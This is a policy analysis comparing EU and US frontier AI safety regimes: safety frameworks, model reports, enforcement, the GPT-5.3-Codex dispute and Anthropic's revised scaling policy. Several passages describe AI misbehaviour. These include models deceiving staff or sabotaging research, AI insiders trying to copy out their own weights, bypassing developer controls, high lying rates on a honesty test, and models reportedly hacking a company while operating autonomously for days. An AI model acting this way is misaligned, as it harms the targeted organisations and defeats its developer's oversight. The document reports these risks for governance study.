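Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies. A signatory of the Code gets no such presumption. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state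 that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a company followed the Code and still broke the Act.

Companies that sign the Code benefit mostly from how the Commission treats them. The European Commission (2025) says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Adherence may also reduce a fine, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and this probably gives them some influence over how the office interprets it.

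A provider that does not sign the Code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The AI Office may also request more information and more access to the provider's models, because it will know less about how the provider works.

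People often call the Code quasi-law, and the gap analysis is a good reason to do so, because a company that refuses to sign may still end up measuring itself against the Code. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's commentary, describes the final text as "far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" than to a voluntary framework. The Commission, however, maintains that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet the ones they already have.

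The Commission is right about the law, since a signatory can withdraw at any time, or leave out a chapter and lose only that chapter's benefits. But William Fry is probably right about how the Code will work in practice, because Article 55 is so general that the Commission will probably use the Code, the only detailed document it has endorsed, to interpret it.

In July 2026 the EU slightly reduced the Code's potential legal force. The amending regulation, contained in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and is separate from the Omnibus that repealed the climate transition plan duty. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure, and give it general validity across the EU. That might have made the Code the only accepted route to compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The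 amended Article 56(6) removes this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Article 55 still refers to an "approved code of practice", which no longer matches the procedure, but under the preamble providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate.

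The split between the Act and the Code also makes the EU's AI duties more durable than its climate duty was. If the Code were withdrawn, the Act would still require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The CSDDD's climate duty concerned only the transition plan, so none of it remained once the EU deleted Article 22.

### From the Framework to the Model Report

The safety chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. A signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1). Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk, how it decides what risk is acceptable, and who is responsible. These topics overlap heavily with the ten in the US laws.

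Two of the required items have no American equivalent. The signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed with a model. These estimates could be especially useful to a regulator, which otherwise learns about a new capability around the time the company sells it.

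Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to implement the Framework, run light evaluations at chosen points during development, and carry out a full risk assessment before release.

The full assessment begins with identifying the risks (Commitment 2). Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
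- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies (Measure 2.2). This range of risks is much broader than SB 53's. A model that helped someone manipulate a national election could pose a systemic risk in the EU, but it would pose a catastrophic risk in California only if it also contributed to mass casualties or enormous property damage.

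Under Commitment 3, the signatory analyses each risk by gathering background information (Measure 3.1), testing the model (3.2), working out how the harm could come about (3.3) and estimating its probability and severity (3.4). The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate", but the AI Office would learn little from a label unless the signatory explained what it meant.

Monitoring continues after a model's release. Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

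The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and reassess the risks.

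This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to prohibiting an unsafe release, now that New York has dropped its deployment ban. The prohibition is weakened by letting the signatory write its own test of what is acceptable. But the signatory has to justify that test to the AI Office, and a poor justification gives the office reason to ask whether the signatory is meeting Article 55. A developer in California does not have to justify its thresholds to any authority.

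Commitments 5 and 6 cover safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that can withstand deliberate attacks. Companies can, for example, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first.

The signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out (Measure 6.1) and adopt security measures that can stop them (6.2). The attackers must include insiders, a term that covers AI models trying to copy themselves out, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could easily exceed that, but the signatory has to plan for one only if it counts as an "expected" threat, which is partly the company's own judgment. The signatory does not have to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

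Before release, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment 7). The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company built it and how it is meant to behave (Measure 7.1)
- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold (7.2)
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and a description of the safeguards and their limits (7.3)
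- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the company was allowed to do without them (7.4)
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much cheaper training method (7.5).

The Model Report gives a regulator much more to check than the summaries in an American transparency report do. The random samples are especially useful because they make it harder for a company to show only its best results.

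Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for all this work. A signatory can satisfy Measure 8.1 through steps such as putting a board committee in charge of oversight and giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, and one indicator of this is that the company does not retaliate against whistleblowers.

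### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The last two commitments, on serious incidents (Commitment 9) and documentation (Commitment 10), largely determine who gets which information.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text, within five business days of the company's final internal approval (Measure 1.4) | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (10.2) |
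| Model Report | Full text by the time of release, except for redactions that national security law requires (7.7) | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition (10.2) |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (9.3) | No duty to publish |
| Details of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request, for at least 10 years after release (10.1) | No duty to publish |

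California does the opposite and gives the public the framework itself. The EU's approach is closer to its treatment of banks' climate-risk plans.

Each approach has a weakness. In California, companies don't have to give any authority the text they redact. In the EU, the AI Office can read everything but must keep it confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the office is doing its job. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which suggests they doubted that it could handle the work at its existing size.

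It is also uncertain how much the public will see. A signatory has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it initially decides for itself whether that condition is met. It can remove sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish anything about a model that it considers as safe as an earlier one. California's law partly makes up for this by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which Europeans can read online. If a provider is below California's revenue threshold, people outside the AI Office may see only the EU summary.

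Suppose Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, signs the Code and plans to release its new model in the EU on 15 March 2027. Harrow's revenue does not matter, and the model's 3 × 10^26 operations are thirty times the EU threshold. A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If Harrow notifies the Commission on 1 September 2026, it must approve the Framework by 29 September and give the AI Office the full text within five business days, by 6 October. That is almost three months before California requires Harrow to have a framework.

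Harrow's Model Report is due on the day of release. If the AI Office considers that Harrow is acting in good faith, Harrow can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Neither document needs the office's approval, and Harrow can release the model without waiting for a reply.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

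Meta is not on the list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Article 55 applies to any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and that company would have to demonstrate compliance by means other than the Code.

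The total of 21 is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the safety chapter covers, because many of the signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, and the chapter does not normally apply to them. Coverage is good among the leading American developers, with Meta the main exception, but poor among the leading Chinese ones.

### When the duties start

New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. These powers include fines.

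The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. The law firm William Fry warned that this could create a two-tier system, because non-signatories had no such promise. (The firm gives the end of this period as 2 August 2025, but the Commission's date is 2026.) The unequal treatment probably made little practical difference, since the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The main risk for non-signatories was that the Commission might later hold failures from that year against them.

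The extra time for older models may not matter much either. In July 2025, the drafting experts named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models, and companies may well have withdrawn such models by August 2027.

Older models could have a longer influence, because companies may be able to use them to justify lighter duties for new ones. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside evaluators free access. A reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. However, a model released before the Commission published the chapter can qualify without it, if the signatory knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.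 This will mainly help smaller and cheaper models, because a new flagship is unlikely to be as safe as a much less capable model from 2025.

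## Must a developer do what its framework says?

In all three US states, a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. California's SB 53 requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and makes failure to comply a violation separate from failure to publish. California doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, or that SB 53 required the company to make the promise it broke.

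New York and Illinois copied this duty, but in Illinois it doesn't start until 2028. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice agree to implement "the processes and measures outlined in their Framework", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

### How a company's wording becomes a legal standard

A regulator usually compares a company's conduct with a rule that the government wrote. In California, the attorney general would use the statute to check that the framework covers the ten required topics, and would then compare the developer's conduct with what the developer wrote in the framework.

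Suppose Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, writes in its framework that two outside teams will each test its safeguards for at least 200 hours before it releases any model above its biological threshold. Harrow then releases such a model after each team has tested for only 150 hours. It has broken the law, and the attorney general could prove it from the teams' invoices. A competitor writes that it will use outside testers "where appropriate", uses none, and releases a similar model. The competitor has probably complied, although it did less than Harrow to check its safeguards.

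A careful lawyer would therefore advise Harrow to promise less or to use less precise wording. Harrow could state a goal instead of committing to a specific step, or leave each decision to an internal committee.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI will have outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The framework's examples of safeguards are not "a definitive checklist". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective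 than the competitor.

SB 53 can't have caused this drafting, because OpenAI published this version in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Some of the discretion is also sensible, since nobody in 2025 could have specified the right tests for a model released two years later. But where the framework only commits OpenAI to doing what it thinks best, a court would struggle to find a breach.

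Precise wording makes a departure from a framework much easier to see. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these policies, but readers can compare the score with the limit themselves.

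Her example from Google is harder to judge. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, and later that it had done additional ones. The rise looks material, but Google chose that term and did not define it with a number.

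SB 53 gives courts little guidance on reading an unclear framework. It tells them to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but the framework is a company document, not part of the act. A judge might borrow from contract law, where courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. That would make vague drafting riskier than it looks. Or a judge might decide that a company deserves fair notice before it pays a penalty, and read the unclear term in the company's favor. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should discourage the vaguest drafting, at least for developers that use one framework everywhere.

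### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 separately prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires. A company could be in breach if its chief executive told an interviewer that outside experts test every model when they test only some. This partly compensates for vague frameworks, because a developer that avoids promising outside tests in its framework still can't falsely tell the public that it runs them.

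The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere claim that nobody had checked could fail the second condition.

This defence protects only statements. If a developer misreads its framework honestly and reasonably, skips a required safeguard and announces that it has complied, the defence should cover the announcement, but it doesn't cover skipping the safeguard. Good faith might persuade a court to lower the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but SB 53 doesn't excuse the failure.

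New York and Illinois also ban materially false statements. The Illinois ban starts in 2027, a year before the state's duty to comply with a framework. During that year, a developer that departed from its framework would not breach the compliance duty, but it could break Illinois law by claiming to have followed the framework.

The closest EU rule is Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The rule does not cover what a company tells the public.

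### Publishing, trying and achieving

Article 22 of the CSDDD required a company to put its transition plan into effect, but applied a "best efforts" standard to the plan's climate aim. The directive's preamble described the duty as one of means, not of results. Companies had to strive for their targets, but circumstances could excuse a company that missed them.

Suppose a steelmaker planned to replace its blast furnaces by 2030 but missed the date because the grid operator connected its new plant late. It would probably have had a good defence. A steelmaker that never ordered the equipment would not have had one, because it had not put its plan into effect.

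SB 53 has no best-efforts clause. "Comply with" is strict on its face, so a developer that tries hard to carry out a promised step and fails has still not complied. In this respect the AI duty is stricter than the climate duty was. But California lets the developer choose both the goal and the steps, whereas the EU set the goal in climate law and excused companies that honestly tried and failed to reach it. A developer can also write "we will make reasonable efforts to" before each step, which gives it the allowance that the directive gave companies for their climate plans.

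The Code of Practice leaves less room for this. It requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, so a signatory can fall short by writing a weak one or by ignoring a good one. The Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the signatory's measures, which permits some vagueness. But under the Code's preamble, the commitments should be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory that relied on a narrow reading to avoid a safeguard would have to explain how that reading served this objective.

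| | Must the company publish the plan? | Must it carry the plan out? | Must it achieve a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with no general allowance for effort | No required level of safety |
| EU AI Act with the Code | A summary, if necessary | Yes, for signatories | It must mitigate systemic risk; signatories must bring it to a level they can justify as acceptable |
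| CSDDD Article 22, as adopted | Under the separate reporting rules | Yes | Best efforts towards compatibility with 1.5 °C |
| CSRD | Yes, or explain why it has none | No | No |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The California duty faced its first public test on 5 February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026).

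High is the lower of the framework's two danger levels. In cybersecurity, it applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was worded more cautiously than Altman's statement. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, but the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High and was treating it as High because it could not rule this out.

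A table in the framework lists the safeguards for each level. If a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

*Misalignment* here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The clause concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, although much of the argument was about the public release.

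The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets the safeguards as necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability.

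OpenAI had already set out this reading in the system card on the day of release, calling its framework's wording "ambiguous" and promising to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so the monitoring could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would. If the clause applied, OpenAI had probably not satisfied it, so the case depends mainly on what the clause means.

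The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in a different column of the table, where OpenAI explains the risks of a High model. One risk it describes is that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass OpenAI's controls. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards in the next column respond to the risks in this one, and that the only misalignment risk among them involves autonomy. The framework gives this argument some support, because OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and tells staff to begin by identifying how the harm could happen.

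The Midas Project's reading is simpler. The column that sets the requirement contains no condition about autonomy, and a reader would expect to find one there if OpenAI had meant it. Two other parts of the framework also favour this reading:

- A separate table deals with long-range autonomy. If a model has it and is High in any category, OpenAI's potential response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. The cybersecurity clause would add little if it applied only to the same models.
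- The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should establish a lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process, and not use it as a reason to skip the process.

The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument on the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. But at least one careful reader had hesitated over the wording before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online summary, lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cybersecurity model and adds "probably".

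Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company has to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it less obvious that the model lacked autonomy, although it falls short of an attack carried out without human direction.

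OpenAI could not be sure that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as if it were. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, yet it took the lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards.

A claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework would therefore be reasonably strong, and good faith would not be a defence. A claim that OpenAI misled the public would be weaker. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards", which is an overstatement if the Midas Project is right. But OpenAI also disclosed the limits of the monitoring in the same document and explained how it reads the clause, so the good-faith defence to this second claim would probably succeed.

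California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over the release. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The subpoena he announced in 2026 came from an investigation of later hacking incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same investigation led to the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI, whose caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to impose them.

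The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models that reportedly operated on their own for days hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their autonomy does not settle what it could do in February.

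The July incident also exposed a problem with the framework's higher level, Critical, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, but accepted that the quoted phrase left room for dispute, because the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. A company can read such a threshold as unmet until a model has demonstrated every kind of attack, which would make the warning very late.

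Legal force could also make companies less cautious when they classify models. If OpenAI had waited for definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, the disputed clause might never have come up. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But he was describing a voluntary policy, and a legal penalty for breaking such a policy would add to the pressure.

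### Writing a separate document for the law

Anthropic has reduced its legal exposure by separating its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy, which contains the detailed commitments. The framework defines levels of risk but does not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

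If this arrangement holds, SB 53 requires Anthropic to comply only with the thinner document. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. A more charitable explanation of Anthropic's motives is that a company that faces a penalty for missing any published goal will publish fewer ambitious goals, so a separate voluntary policy may let it say more about what it hopes to do. The public can't assume that a developer's best-known safety policy is the legally enforceable one.

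A developer may publish a detailed voluntary policy alongside the framework it publishes to meet SB 53. The voluntary policy also seems to fit the law's definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it, so the attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with both documents. The more natural reading is that the duty applies to the framework published to meet the law, but the definition doesn't rule out the broader one.

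The ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company states in a voluntary policy that it tests every model in a certain way, and it doesn't, the statement may be unlawful even though the policy is not binding. A promise about the future carries less legal risk. If the company sincerely intended to pause development in some situation and later changed its mind, its original statement was probably not false when made.

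It can also be hard to tell which document a developer is legally required to follow. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law". In July, she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. OpenAI wrote the document voluntarily, but must follow it if it is also the framework OpenAI relies on for SB 53. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reportedly argued about what the framework meant, not whether the law applied to it. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks conspicuously, but not to identify which of their other safety policies they regard as voluntary.

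## How often must a framework be updated, and can it be weakened?

A large frontier developer in California must review its framework at least once a year, but it may weaken the framework at any time. SB 53 only requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice limits weakening indirectly, because a signatory's Framework must stay "state-of-the-art". The repealed climate duty in Article 22 of the CSDDD limited weakening more directly by fixing the goal that every plan had to serve.

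### The rules side by side

Under SB 53, a developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once per year, so a review that changes nothing satisfies the law. The developer must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but only if the change is a "material modification". The California Legislature did not define "material" or set any standard for the justification. It also did not require the developer to notify a state office, mark the changes or keep the old version online.

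The ban on misleading statements limits what a developer can say in its justification. A developer that dropped a safeguard to save money could break the law by claiming that the safeguard didn't work, but it would comply if it openly gave cost as its reason.

A developer can also set itself stricter update rules than the statute does. Its framework must describe any criteria that trigger an update, and the developer must comply with its framework. If it promises there to carry out a review after every serious incident, it must do so.

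New York's amended RAISE Act has the same yearly review and 30-day rule, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which described the amendment before the governor signed it. New York's regulator can add publication requirements, so it could ask developers to send it each new version. Illinois uses California's wording for the framework's ten topics, so a framework there must also describe how the developer will update it. Developers must follow that process starting in 2028.

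Measure 1.3 of the Code is more demanding. A signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The signatory will change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable.
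- A serious incident or near miss involving its own model, or a similar model, suggests that the risks are unacceptable.
- A model's risks have changed materially, for instance because its safeguards have become less effective or its capabilities have grown.

Because of the second example, a near miss at one company can oblige its competitors to reassess their own Frameworks.

In the assessment, the signatory checks whether the Framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record each time it failed to follow the Framework, with the reasons, and plan remedies if this could happen again. SB 53 doesn't require such a record.

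Article 22 required companies to update their climate plans every 12 months, not just review them, and to describe their progress towards their targets.

| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | CSDDD Article 22, as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular duty | Review at least once a year | Assess at least every 12 months | Update every 12 months |
| Earlier review | If the developer's own framework requires it | If there are reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework or adherence to it | No separate trigger |
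| Who learns of a change | The public, within 30 days if the change is material | The AI Office, within five business days of final approval | The public, under the separate reporting rules |
| Explanation | A justification for a material change | A changelog of how and why the text changed | A description of progress towards the targets |
| Limit on weakening | The framework must still cover the ten topics | It must stay state-of-the-art, and risks must be acceptable | The plan must still aim, through best efforts, at 1.5 °C and climate neutrality by 2050 |

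A yearly review is a light requirement for the leading developers, which already revise their policies more often. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of November 2025, and all five versions dated from April to September of that year.

### Why an outside target matters

Suppose a carmaker had promised under Article 22 to halve its emissions by 2035, and then lowered the target to a 30% cut. A national authority could have asked whether the new plan still aimed at limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The carmaker might have been able to justify the change, since it owed only best efforts. But the authority could have compared the new plan with the 1.5 °C goal, which the carmaker had no power to change.

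California's attorney general has no such goal to use. If a developer raises its biological threshold so that fewer models need safeguards, the attorney general can check whether the new framework covers the ten topics and whether the developer has published an honest reason for the change. SB 53 does not let the attorney general reject the change on the ground that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

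This is partly because governments have agreed on a temperature limit and on ways to count emissions, but not on an acceptable probability that an AI model will help kill more than 50 people.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Earlier versions, going back to September 2023, had included that commitment.

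Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that some former commitments now appear only as recommendations to the industry. One is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. The safeguards Anthropic already had, including those against chemical and biological misuse, remain.

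Anthropic also raised a threshold for AI that can do AI research, from fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company to compressing two years of AI progress into one. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company no longer commits to writing this case.

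Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to the policy's update page (Anthropic (2026)). A skeptical reader will conclude that Anthropic changed a threshold it was about to cross. In its favor, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks the same day, although it had concluded that the old policy did not require an affirmative case.

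Under the new policy, Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade its own progress. The roadmap is closer to Article 22's yearly progress description than anything in SB 53 is, except that Anthropic writes the goals and can change them. By April it had met two of them. It replaced one, launching ambitious security research projects, with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

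### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

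Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of the revision. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

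Press coverage emphasised competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

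Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because Anthropic would have faced far more scrutiny for breaking a promise to pause than for admitting high risk in a report and justifying going ahead. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept no matter what its competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

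The collective-action argument gives a serious reason why a company might refuse to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't make the less demanding promises that Williams and Freund describe, or why it needed to drop the affirmative case, which mostly required analysis and writing.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in the earlier versions of its framework. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the framework's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

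Version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic now begins with the lower level of safeguards and promises more in certain situations, which concern *highly capable* models, roughly those that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
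- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.

It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's much better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

In each case, the company needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. It judges that evidence itself and concedes that it will often lack enough information. The promises to delay may never apply in a close race between several secretive companies.

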